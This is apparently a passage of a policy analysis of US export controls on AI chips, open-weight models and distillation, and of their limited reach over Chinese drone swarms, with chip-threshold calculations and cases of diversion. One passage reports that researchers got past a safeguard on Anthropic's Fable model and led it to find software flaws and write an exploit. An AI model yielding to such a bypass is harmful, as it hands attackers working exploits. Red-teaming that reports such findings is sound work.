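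PLA units may keep asking for Nvidia chips simply because they are better or more convenient. According to AsiaOne, the Commission found that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail more advanced American ones, and many researchers already have software written for Nvidia's. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". That suggests the restrictions were only an inconvenience, though a serving officer has little reason to admit to serious harm.

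Rizzo's argument is weaker for models. By Bresnick's figures, Huawei's 750,000 chips amount to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. China can therefore probably supply the PLA's laboratories and still be badly short of chips for training the best models. If so, controls hurt the PLA mainly by holding back companies such as DeepSeek, and stopping small purchases by PLA units matters less than one would expect from the attention they get.

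### What this means for swarms

The documents connect American chips to swarms only loosely. The purposes listed in the table are mostly modelling, training and simulation. Probasco and colleagues don't mention American hardware when they describe the requests about controlling 80 aircraft or passing data within a swarm. That could partly be because they left most requests for vehicles and chips for later, but supporters of denial still have little direct evidence.

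Reuters found about two dozen tenders and patents on using AI to help drones recognise and track targets, or work together in formation with little human intervention. One patent filing came from Beihang University, which is using DeepSeek to improve how a swarm makes decisions. This is the most direct link between a Chinese swarm and a model trained on American chips, but the swarm's targets are "low, slow, small", meaning drones and light aircraft, so it might defend a base as easily as attack one. Reuters adds that a patent doesn't necessarily mean a working system exists.

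The DeepSeek system for controlling unmanned vehicles would probably turn a commander's order into tasks, as the language models in the American designs do. Chip controls can't take away the DeepSeek models that the PLA already has, but they could make future models worse than they would otherwise be. A better model might make fewer mistakes with complicated orders, which would be useful, though swarms don't depend on language models.

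Chips could also help earlier, when engineers develop a swarm's software. The Rocket Force university trained its target-detection program on A100s, and the simulations used for reinforcement learning can require a lot of computing power. But none of the documents shows that this work needs the most advanced chips.

China's own claims suggest that it hasn't been waiting for American chips and models. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that CETC, a state-owned defence electronics company, says one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones. In a state television video, engineers said the drones could finish a mission with no signal. The institute finds this somewhat credible because Chinese civilian companies have made similar claims, though those could be exaggerated as well. If CETC is telling the truth, the chip controls in force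 since 2022 didn't prevent it from building such a swarm.

The case for withholding chips is stronger for the work that fills most of CSET's study: combining data from many sensors, tracking ships and advising commanders. In a war over Taiwan, software that found American ships would help China aim its missiles as well as its drones. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University say their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters, which reported the claim, couldn't verify it, and the speed would be useful only if the assessments were good. Concern about this kind of planning and targeting is a reason to support chip controls even if Chinese swarms would work well without American chips.

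CSET may be able to settle some of this. McFaul and Bresnick said in April that studies of the PLA's requests for language models and computing power were forthcoming, and Probasco and colleagues had promised one on drones and other unmanned systems. CSET's list of reports up to September 2026 includes one on tracking AI chips but none of the promised studies. The study of unmanned systems would matter most here, because it could show whether PLA units ask for American chips when they buy drone swarms.

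## Which parts of a drone swarm can export controls reach?

The American control lists are already public, so anyone can check a swarm against them part by part without waiting for CSET's study, which may eventually show what the PLA buys for its swarms. BIS keeps the list of dual-use goods, and the State Department keeps the US Munitions List, which covers weapons. The table starts with the drone and ends with the large computers that support it.

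| Layer | Who makes it | Does a sale to China need an American licence? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Mainly Chinese companies | Armed drones and longer-flying civil ones do | Chinese drones |
| Motors and batteries | Mainly Chinese companies | Generally not | Chinese parts |
| Cameras and radios | Electronics companies in many countries, including China | Many thermal cameras and military radios do | Chinese parts |
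| Onboard processor | Nvidia and others, including Chinese designers | Only the most powerful do | Older or Chinese chips |
| Recognition software | Researchers and companies worldwide | Not if it is already public | Free programs, retrained on new pictures |
| Coordination software | Defence companies, startups and universities | Yes, if it can run a swarm | Published methods, Chinese software |
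| Training in simulation | Robotics, games and defence companies | Military simulators and data-centre chips do | Free simulators, gaming chips, Chinese chips |
| Large models for planning and design | American and Chinese AI companies | The chips do, but published models don't | Chinese models |

The table leaves out a general rule that exporters need a licence for many ordinary electronics if they know the buyer is the Chinese military. The rule is hard to enforce for parts that pass through several dealers, as the Western components in Russian and Iranian drones suggest.

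### Airframes, batteries, cameras and radios

American export controls can do least about the body of the drone, because China dominates that industry. The Chinese company DJI has more than two-thirds of the global drone market, according to studies cited in New Vision's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026). Other Chinese companies sell drones too, so China's total share must be higher. The DJI figure probably reflects camera drones more than military ones, but Chinese companies also make most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and most of the rare-earth magnets used in electric motors.

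BIS treats the smallest civil drones as ordinary goods. The current entry (Federal Register, 2026) covers drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight if they can stay up for at least an hour, or for 30 minutes if they can also fly steadily in gusts of 46 kilometres an hour. It doesn't cover an unarmed quadcopter that flies for 20 minutes.

In January 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences to export drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. It cited "broad foreign availability", meaning buyers can easily get such drones from suppliers outside the controls. China isn't a member, so exports there still need a licence, but Chinese buyers have little reason to want an American drone of this kind.

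The rules for parts are looser still. The drone entry covers kits that turn piloted aircraft into drones, but it covers engines only if they were designed for drones that fly above 15,240 metres. The 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security lists battery cells, but a note to the entry exempts batteries, even those with a single cell.

American rules cover many thermal cameras, which drones use at night, but Chinese manufacturers make those too. *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything* (chinatechbite, 2026), a newsletter's translation of a Chinese analysis, reports that even China's own export list usually leaves out standard cameras, small motors and short-range video links. The list does include radio links that can control more than ten aircraft from one station, so Chinese companies presumably have such links to sell.

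### The formula for chips

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

*M* is how many trillion multiply-and-add calculations the chip can do per second, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because each calculation counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count the same way, so TPP is usually the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its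 TPP is the highest result.

Advertised speeds often rely on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. This typically doubles the figure on Nvidia's chips. BIS requires exporters to use the "dense" speed, which is measured without the shortcut.

Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Chips designed or marketed for data centres also face lower thresholds based on performance density, which BIS calculates by dividing TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. These chips need a licence if their TPP is at least 2,400 and their density is at least 1.6, or if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their density is at least 3.2. A density of 5.92 or more moves them into the stricter of two groups.

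Nvidia's specifications list the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without. The table compares the H200 with three onboard modules. The T5000 and T4000 figures come from Nvidia's Jetson Thor announcement.

| Chip | Intended use | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bits | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Data centres | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 330% |
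| Jetson T5000 | Robots | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 | 86% |
| Jetson T4000 | Robots | 600 | 4 | 2,400 | 50% |
| Jetson TX1 (2015) | Drones and robots | about 1 | 16 | about 16 | 0.3% |

The T5000 avoids the rule's thresholds because of two details. First, the rule excludes the gains from sparsity, which Nvidia includes in its headline speed of 2,070 trillion operations per second. That speed would give a TPP of 8,280, above the main threshold. Second, the lower thresholds do not apply to robot chips. If they did, the T5000 would need an area of almost 2,600 square millimetres to avoid them, about three times that of the largest chip a factory can normally print in one piece.

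Most drones need much less than this. The T5000 draws 40 to 130 watts and its developer kit costs $3,499, so it would suit a large drone better than a small one that destroys itself on its target. The TX1, which flew in the Perdix swarm in 2016, has about one three-hundredth of the TPP at which a chip needs a licence.

Wiring robot modules together to get around the controls would be a poor way to train a large model, which takes fast memory and fast links between chips. Four T5000s have slightly more TPP than one H200, and four developer kits cost about $14,000, while Northwestern Polytechnical University paid around $61,500 for each of its H200s. But each T5000 can move only 273 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, so four together move less than a quarter of the H200's 4,800.

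### The thresholds and the chips keep moving

Exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China requires a licence, but exporters now have a better chance of getting one. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 is within both limits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that total shipments to China will be no more than half of those to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples.

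*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the new policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The policy therefore weakens the controls where they had the most effect, and does not affect the small processors they never covered.

The controls may later cover onboard modules. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. If robot modules improve at a similar rate, the T5000's successor will exceed the 4,800 threshold unless BIS raises it. BIS's April 2026 amendment in the Federal Register left the threshold unchanged and only postponed a deadline. Exporters might still be able to ship the new modules, after notifying BIS, under a licence exception for chips not meant for data centres.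 Older modules, which are good enough for many drones, would stay outside the controls.

China also has its own designers of small processors, such as Rockchip and Horizon Robotics. Many Chinese designers depend on foreign factories, and BIS has tried to stop those factories from making controlled chips by mistake. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is for data centres until it has evidence otherwise. But it can clear a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors by packaging it outside China and confirming the count. An H200 has 80 billion transistors, but a processor for a small drone needs far fewer than 30 billion, so a factory can clear it this way.

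### How much computing does recognition take?

These limits hardly affect a drone's recognition software, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a small detection network needs 30 billion operations to analyse one picture. At 30 pictures per second, that is 0.9 trillion operations per second. Programs rarely use a chip's full speed, so if this one uses only 10% of it, the drone needs a chip capable of 9 trillion operations per second. At 16 bits, that is a TPP of 144, or 3% of the threshold.

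Training the network takes more computing, but still not much. Each picture costs about three times as much as before, because the training program also has to work out how to correct the network's errors. With 100,000 labelled pictures and 100 passes through them, the total is

30 billion × 3 × 100,000 × 100 = 9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

At 10% of full 16-bit speed, an H200 would train this network in about two and a half hours and a T5000 in just under ten. A rival with no data-centre chips could therefore train it overnight on a T5000, a module made for robots. A hundred times as much training would take a single T5000 about six weeks. Good images are probably harder to get than computing power. An army would want thousands of images of enemy vehicles in bad weather, under camouflage and through a thermal camera.

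DeepSeek reported that training its large language model V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates about as fast as an H200. That is roughly a million times as long as the detection network would take. Controls aimed at large training clusters therefore mainly affect general models and the planning, simulation and design work that uses them. They have little direct effect on a small recognition program inside a drone.

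Bresnick wants stricter controls but calls it "unreasonable" to expect them to threaten China's military AI ambitions across the board, because computer vision doesn't necessarily need advanced chips.

### Coordination software and simulators

American export rules address swarming most directly in the US Munitions List, which includes flight-control systems for drones "with swarming capability", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The list describes these as drones that interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and that can adapt to changes as they happen or, if armed, "coordinate targeting". Washington bans arms sales to China, so an American company can't legally sell China a product that fits this description.

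An export ban keeps finished, tested software from the PLA. This has some value because much of the effort in building a swarm goes into making the program work despite unreliable radios, bad weather and drones from different manufacturers. But a ban can't withhold methods that are already public. Choi and colleagues published their auction method in 2009, and the task-sharing methods that Lott and Honary tested ran on a laptop. American arms rules generally exempt published research. CETC's claimed swarm of 96 drones suggests that Chinese engineers can do the remaining work themselves.

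The munitions list also covers software that simulates battle management, military test scenarios and the effects of weapons. General robot simulators and game engines mostly fall outside it, and several are free. A developer could use one to train drones to search together, then add models of jamming and air defences.

Chip controls affect simulation more than recognition, because reinforcement learning can take millions of simulated flights, and more realistic flights need more computing. A laptop can simulate ten drones as dots on a grid, but rendering what a hundred drones would see through their cameras takes far more computing power. Gaming chips can do much of this work, and those with a TPP below 4,800 have the same exemption as robot modules. A shortage of data-centre chips would therefore probably slow this training or make it less realistic without preventing it.

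### Could better large models produce better small ones?

Supporters of controls have a good reply, which is that a country with better large models might be able to make better programs for the small chips in its drones. A large model could design more varied simulations. It could produce synthetic data (artificial pictures or labels for training), which would help with the shortage of good images. It could also write and test thousands of versions of the drone's software. BIS's 2023 argument that large models can improve weapons design would cover all of these uses.

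There is good evidence that a large model can improve a small one. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The version that learned from the answers of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American high-school mathematics competition. The version that learned by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%. The robotics industry is taking a similar approach. Nvidia's GR00T platform combines general robot models, synthetic data and a simulated environment with a small computer that runs the resulting model.

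The evidence for drones in combat is much weaker. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but nobody can be sure that a simulated tank under a camouflage net looks like a real one. There seems to be no public test of how much a leading model improves a drone's ability to find targets, compared with using an older model or adding more real pictures.

A rival also needs far less computing power if it can use an existing large model, because creating one takes a huge cluster, while labeling pictures with it can be done on a single chip. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters labels 100,000 pictures, processing 1,000 tokens (small chunks of text or image) for each. At about two operations per parameter for every token, the job takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H200 running at 10% of its peak speed would finish in about 39 hours.

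The reply is therefore strongest for abilities found only in models that the rival can't build, download or use over a network. Automated engineering may be the best example. Thousands of AI agents working on drone software would need a lot of computing every day, so a chip shortage would limit their work even if they ran on a free model. Chip controls could matter a great deal for swarms if such agents prove much better than human engineers, but they will matter less if progress depends more on test flights and reports from the front.

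### Open weights and distillation

AI can also spread without chips crossing a border, most simply when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer needs a large cluster to train the model, but anyone who downloads it needs only enough computing power to run it. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Once people have copied the file, the developer can't take it back.

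Distillation can pass on some of a model's ability even if its weights stay secret. The steps are fairly simple:

1. A developer writes a large number of tasks, such as an order from a commander together with a map.
2. The developer sends them to a large model over the internet and saves its answers.
3. A program or a person removes the bad answers.
4. The developer trains a small model to give similar answers.

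The small model learns only what the examples cover, and it can copy mistakes the developer missed. It won't acquire secret military knowledge that the large model never had. But a developer can hide the purpose of the tasks, because dividing a forest among drones searching for a missing hiker is much the same problem as dividing it among drones searching for soldiers.

The two methods also work together. Even at 4 bits each, R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 336 gigabytes, too much for the T5000's 128 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models and published their weights. In Nvidia's tests, a Thor computer ran the 32-billion-parameter version at about 83 tokens per second while handling up to eight requests at once, nearly five times as fast as the previous-generation module. A module with a TPP below the threshold can thus run a model that got some of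 its ability from a far larger one.

American export controls have never covered open-weight models, which anyone can download. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but it applied only to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration later abandoned the framework that included this control.

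Chip controls can still weaken or delay the models that a rival's developers publish next, but this helps only if developers elsewhere don't publish better ones. If an American company publishes a better model, Chinese engineers can use it even if they have few chips. Russia, Iran and any armed group with a suitable computer can likewise use models that Chinese companies publish.

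## How well have controls on chips and models held?

If they hold, controls on data-centre chips could slow a rival's planning, simulation and design work, though they don't cover the small processors inside its drones. Since 2022 the controls have kept Chinese developers short of computing power, but some restricted chips have still reached China. Washington has also rewritten the rules repeatedly, once to let more chips through.

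### From the 2022 rule to the November 2026 rule

The October 2022 rule restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its restricted chips but had slower links, and sold them legally in China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that test with the current one, which covers both chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, so V3 is better evidence that the threshold was badly set than that chips were smuggled.

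The Biden administration's last major change was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and introduced the control on closed model weights. Industry and several allies protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before the framework was due to take effect, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

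The United States loosened its controls most in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case. Shipments to China are capped at half of those to American customers, which still allows a lot of trade. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000.

Two later measures in 2026 tightened the rules. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any foreign country. In November, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the rental of these chips abroad and formally repealed the diffusion framework. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)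 reported on 16 November that this rule had taken effect immediately, but its text made it effective on publication, which was 19 November.

### Resale, subsidiaries and rented chips

Chinese companies have obtained the use of restricted chips in three main ways, and only the first is smuggling.

| Route | How it works | American rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | A dealer in a third country buys chips for a supposed local customer and sends them on to China | Illegal without a licence since 2022 | False paperwork, and dealers that nobody has investigated |
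| Foreign subsidiaries | A Chinese company's branch abroad buys the chips and keeps them there | Licence required since November 2023 | Buyers that hide who owns them |
| Rented computing | A data centre abroad owns the chips, and a Chinese company uses them over a network | Largely unrestricted until November 2026 | Rentals below the threshold, and exempt uses |

The rule on subsidiaries was unclear for about a year. The diffusion framework had moved it to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the framework, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS replied in May 2026 that it did (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not estimate how many chips subsidiaries had bought in the meantime, and it let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had.

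Renting chips remained legal for much longer. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy, and train a model on them without breaking American law.

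The November rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips rather than access to them. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to a data centre that takes on such customers after buying the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a "large amount" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, added up across data centres that work as one.

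Each H200 counts for 15,832 towards the limit, so a data centre can rent out 757 of them without exceeding it. Training DeepSeek's V3 on that many would take about five months. The rule should therefore hinder companies that want to train much bigger models, or to train them quickly. It would do little to stop the sort of work PLA units advertise for. The sixteen H100s that the laboratory asked for come to about 2% of the limit. Other rules do forbid some kinds of help to foreign militaries.

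The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose what shoppers and social media users see, may also be hard to police. The chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, and customers such as ByteDance do both, so someone at the data centre has to check what the chips are being used for.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials will decide case by case, so they may approve some of the rentals. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. Sales to American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

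### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International drew the most attention to these routes. The Singapore company rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. American officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China.

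Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and the Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated whether anyone made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is also investigating.

Nobody has yet proved that Megaspeed diverted anything. BIS put it and six related companies on the Entity List in late November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the official reason was a "significant risk" of diversion. Much of Megaspeed's known business was renting, which was probably lawful at the time. The case is mainly about a gap in the rules if most of the chips are still in Malaysia, but about enforcement if many of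 them are in China.

The timing reflects badly on enforcement either way, because the listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped its own sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to act. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. If officials may delay a control to protect a trade truce, it is less dependable than its text suggests.

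Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The company reinstated him on the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How many chips have got through?

Smuggling is hidden, so estimates of its scale vary widely. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If each of those chips does the work of three Huawei chips, the median is equivalent to 420,000 Huawei chips, more than half of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

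At the roughly $61,500 that Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for each H200, the $12 billion in Megaspeed deals would buy about 195,000 chips, which gives a rough idea of how many one company could add. Megaspeed could have diverted at most that many at that price, and the true number may be far lower. It may have bought more chips than this estimate, because wholesale prices are lower, or fewer, because the deals may have included newer chips or whole servers.

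Small leaks are easier to confirm. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) adds to the evidence that organisations on the Entity List can still find sellers. But a few chips at a university help China less than one big data centre would, and the legal quota for H200s could supply more chips than either.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The US government has also tried once to control access to models directly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners working on cyber defence. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Three days later, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

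Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The worry was hacking rather than drones. Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

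The order applied only to foreigners, but it ended access for everybody because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that if recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop.

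Lutnick lifted the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses more harmless requests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly why officials had changed their minds.

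Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains the best argument that the order achieved little. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but if it is right, the order withheld a capability that foreign intelligence services could already get from a Chinese company. Withholding Mythos might still be useful, since Anthropic says that Mythos can find and exploit flaws better than any other model.

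The order also rested on uncertain law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order's two new claims, that a model is itself a controlled item and that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. The second claim contradicts the position BIS had held on remote access since 2009. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

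The episode showed that the US government can shut off a closed model within hours, which it can't do with chips already in a foreign data centre. But it couldn't cut off only the people it was worried about. BIS has since moved away from a general control on models. When it repealed the diffusion framework in November, it also deleted the entry for model weights from its control list. Any new restriction on a model would presumably need another special order or a new rule.

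### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of these legal doubts. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by New York Republican Michael Lawler, would give BIS explicit power to regulate the use of controlled chips over a network. It has passed the House but not the Senate. The November rule already does part of what Lawler wants, but a statute would be harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to drop.

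The Associated Press reported in mid-November that senators were also considering bills to let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, to have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and to press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Tracking would address the Megaspeed problem most directly, because sellers now have little idea where a chip is once the first buyer has it. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

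### The gap in chips and the gap in models

China is very far behind in production. By Bresnick's figures, Huawei's American competitors produce more than 100 times as much computing capacity as Huawei does. Counting other Chinese makers, such as Cambricon, would narrow the gap somewhat.

The gap between the best models is much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Such comparisons cover released models, so they may understate the American lead when companies restrict access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

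A rough calculation shows that these two gaps are far from consistent. If staying at the frontier takes four times as much computing every year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing would be about 3.3 years behind, because 4^3.3 is about 100. A seven-month lag corresponds to having a little less than half of the leader's computing.

Several things could account for the difference. Besides this year's Chinese chips, Chinese developers have Nvidia chips that were bought legally, smuggled or rented. American chips go to customers all over the world, who use many of them to answer users' questions rather than to train models. It is also cheaper to follow than to lead, because a follower can read published research, study open-weight models and use distillation.

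The shortage may therefore limit how much work China can get out of its best model more than it limits how good that model is. A country seven months behind in models could be much further behind in how many AI engineers it can run at once.

It is hard to establish how much of this is due to the controls, but the case is strongest for chip production. Huawei cannot use the leading Taiwanese factories, and the Dutch company ASML has never been allowed to ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Chinese chipmakers were behind before these restrictions, but they would almost certainly be producing more good AI chips if they could buy those machines.

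The effect of the controls on models is hard to measure because there is little earlier competition to compare with. The first rule came less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nearly all of the competition in chatbots has taken place under controls. American companies also had a head start and more money to spend, which could explain some of their lead. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to credit American policy, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The controls probably explain a large part of the gap in chips and a smaller part of the gap in models, but nobody has a good way to calculate their share of the gap in models.

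### How much time has denial bought, and who has used it?

The controls have not completely stopped the PLA from using advanced American chips, since military-linked universities are still buying them. Few supporters defend the policy as a complete cutoff, and Bresnick and Amodei hope only for delay. In November, BIS wrote only that its new restrictions would "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models.

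The delay caused by the controls is the difference between China's seven-month lag and the lag it would have had without them. If Chinese developers would have been three months behind anyway, the controls have added four months. If they would have drawn level, the controls have added seven, and if they would have been ahead, more than seven. For as long as the lag lasts, the leader gets each new ability seven months before its rival.

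The delay is probably shorter for swarms, because the software on the drones needs so little computing power. Any delay would come in simulation or automated engineering, and there is no public evidence of how much a chip shortage has slowed that work.

The American military has so far not made good use of the time gained from the controls. Replicator began the year after the first controls and stalled within two years. Most of the money requested for autonomous warfare in 2027 is still in doubt. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating almost exactly five years after the October 2022 rule.

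There has been some progress, including the Camp Blanding test. But military production is slow compared with the lag between Chinese and American models. Replacing the Patriot interceptors used against Iran takes about two years, more than three times the average lag.

A lead in AI helps the Pentagon only if it can use the leading models. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters. By June the government was trying to keep Anthropic's newest models away from Chinese and Russian intelligence while still in an open dispute with the company over the military's use of them in autonomous weapons.

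## What happened when states tried to stop the spread of drones themselves?

Chip controls are only four years old, too new to show their long-term results. Governments have tried to limit the spread of large drones since 1987, so drones are the closest historical test. The United States refused to sell armed drones to most countries, and China and Turkey sold them instead. In August 2026 the United States loosened its rules on smaller drones, partly because buyers could get them elsewhere. But refusals seem to have held some countries back while there were few other sellers, and the best AI chips still have very few makers.

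### A missile agreement that also covered drones

Seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members and also covers delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. It isn't a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members agree on common guidelines and apply them through their own export laws.

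The guidelines are strictest for Category I, which includes any complete missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, but may approve them on rare occasions. Category II includes other drones that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever they carry, and gives members more discretion.

These rules cover drones because drones seemed closer to missiles than to aircraft in 1987. Most then flew one-way missions as test targets or made short surveillance flights, Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann explain in a 2020 essay that Al Majalla reprinted as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. The American Reaper flies for many hours and returns to base, but it is in the same category as a ballistic missile because it can carry more than 500 kilograms. An F-16 can carry far more, but the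 regime exempts piloted aircraft.

Changing the rules requires every member to agree. In 2018 the United States proposed moving drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour into Category II, which would have loosened export limits on the Reaper but not on cruise missiles. After two years of talks without agreement, it adopted the change on its own. In the official defence of that decision, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020) argued that the old rule gave the market to the least responsible sellers. In September 2025 the United States went further and began reviewing drone sales as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025) writes in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

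### China and Turkey sold them instead

By Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann's count, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Eighteen more countries obtained them by the end of 2019. Eleven of those bought from China, and only France bought from the United States.

Many buyers of Chinese drones were American partners. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data* lists 181 Chinese drones delivered to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, 163 of them capable of strikes. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, all large buyers of American weapons, accounted for 57% of the sales.

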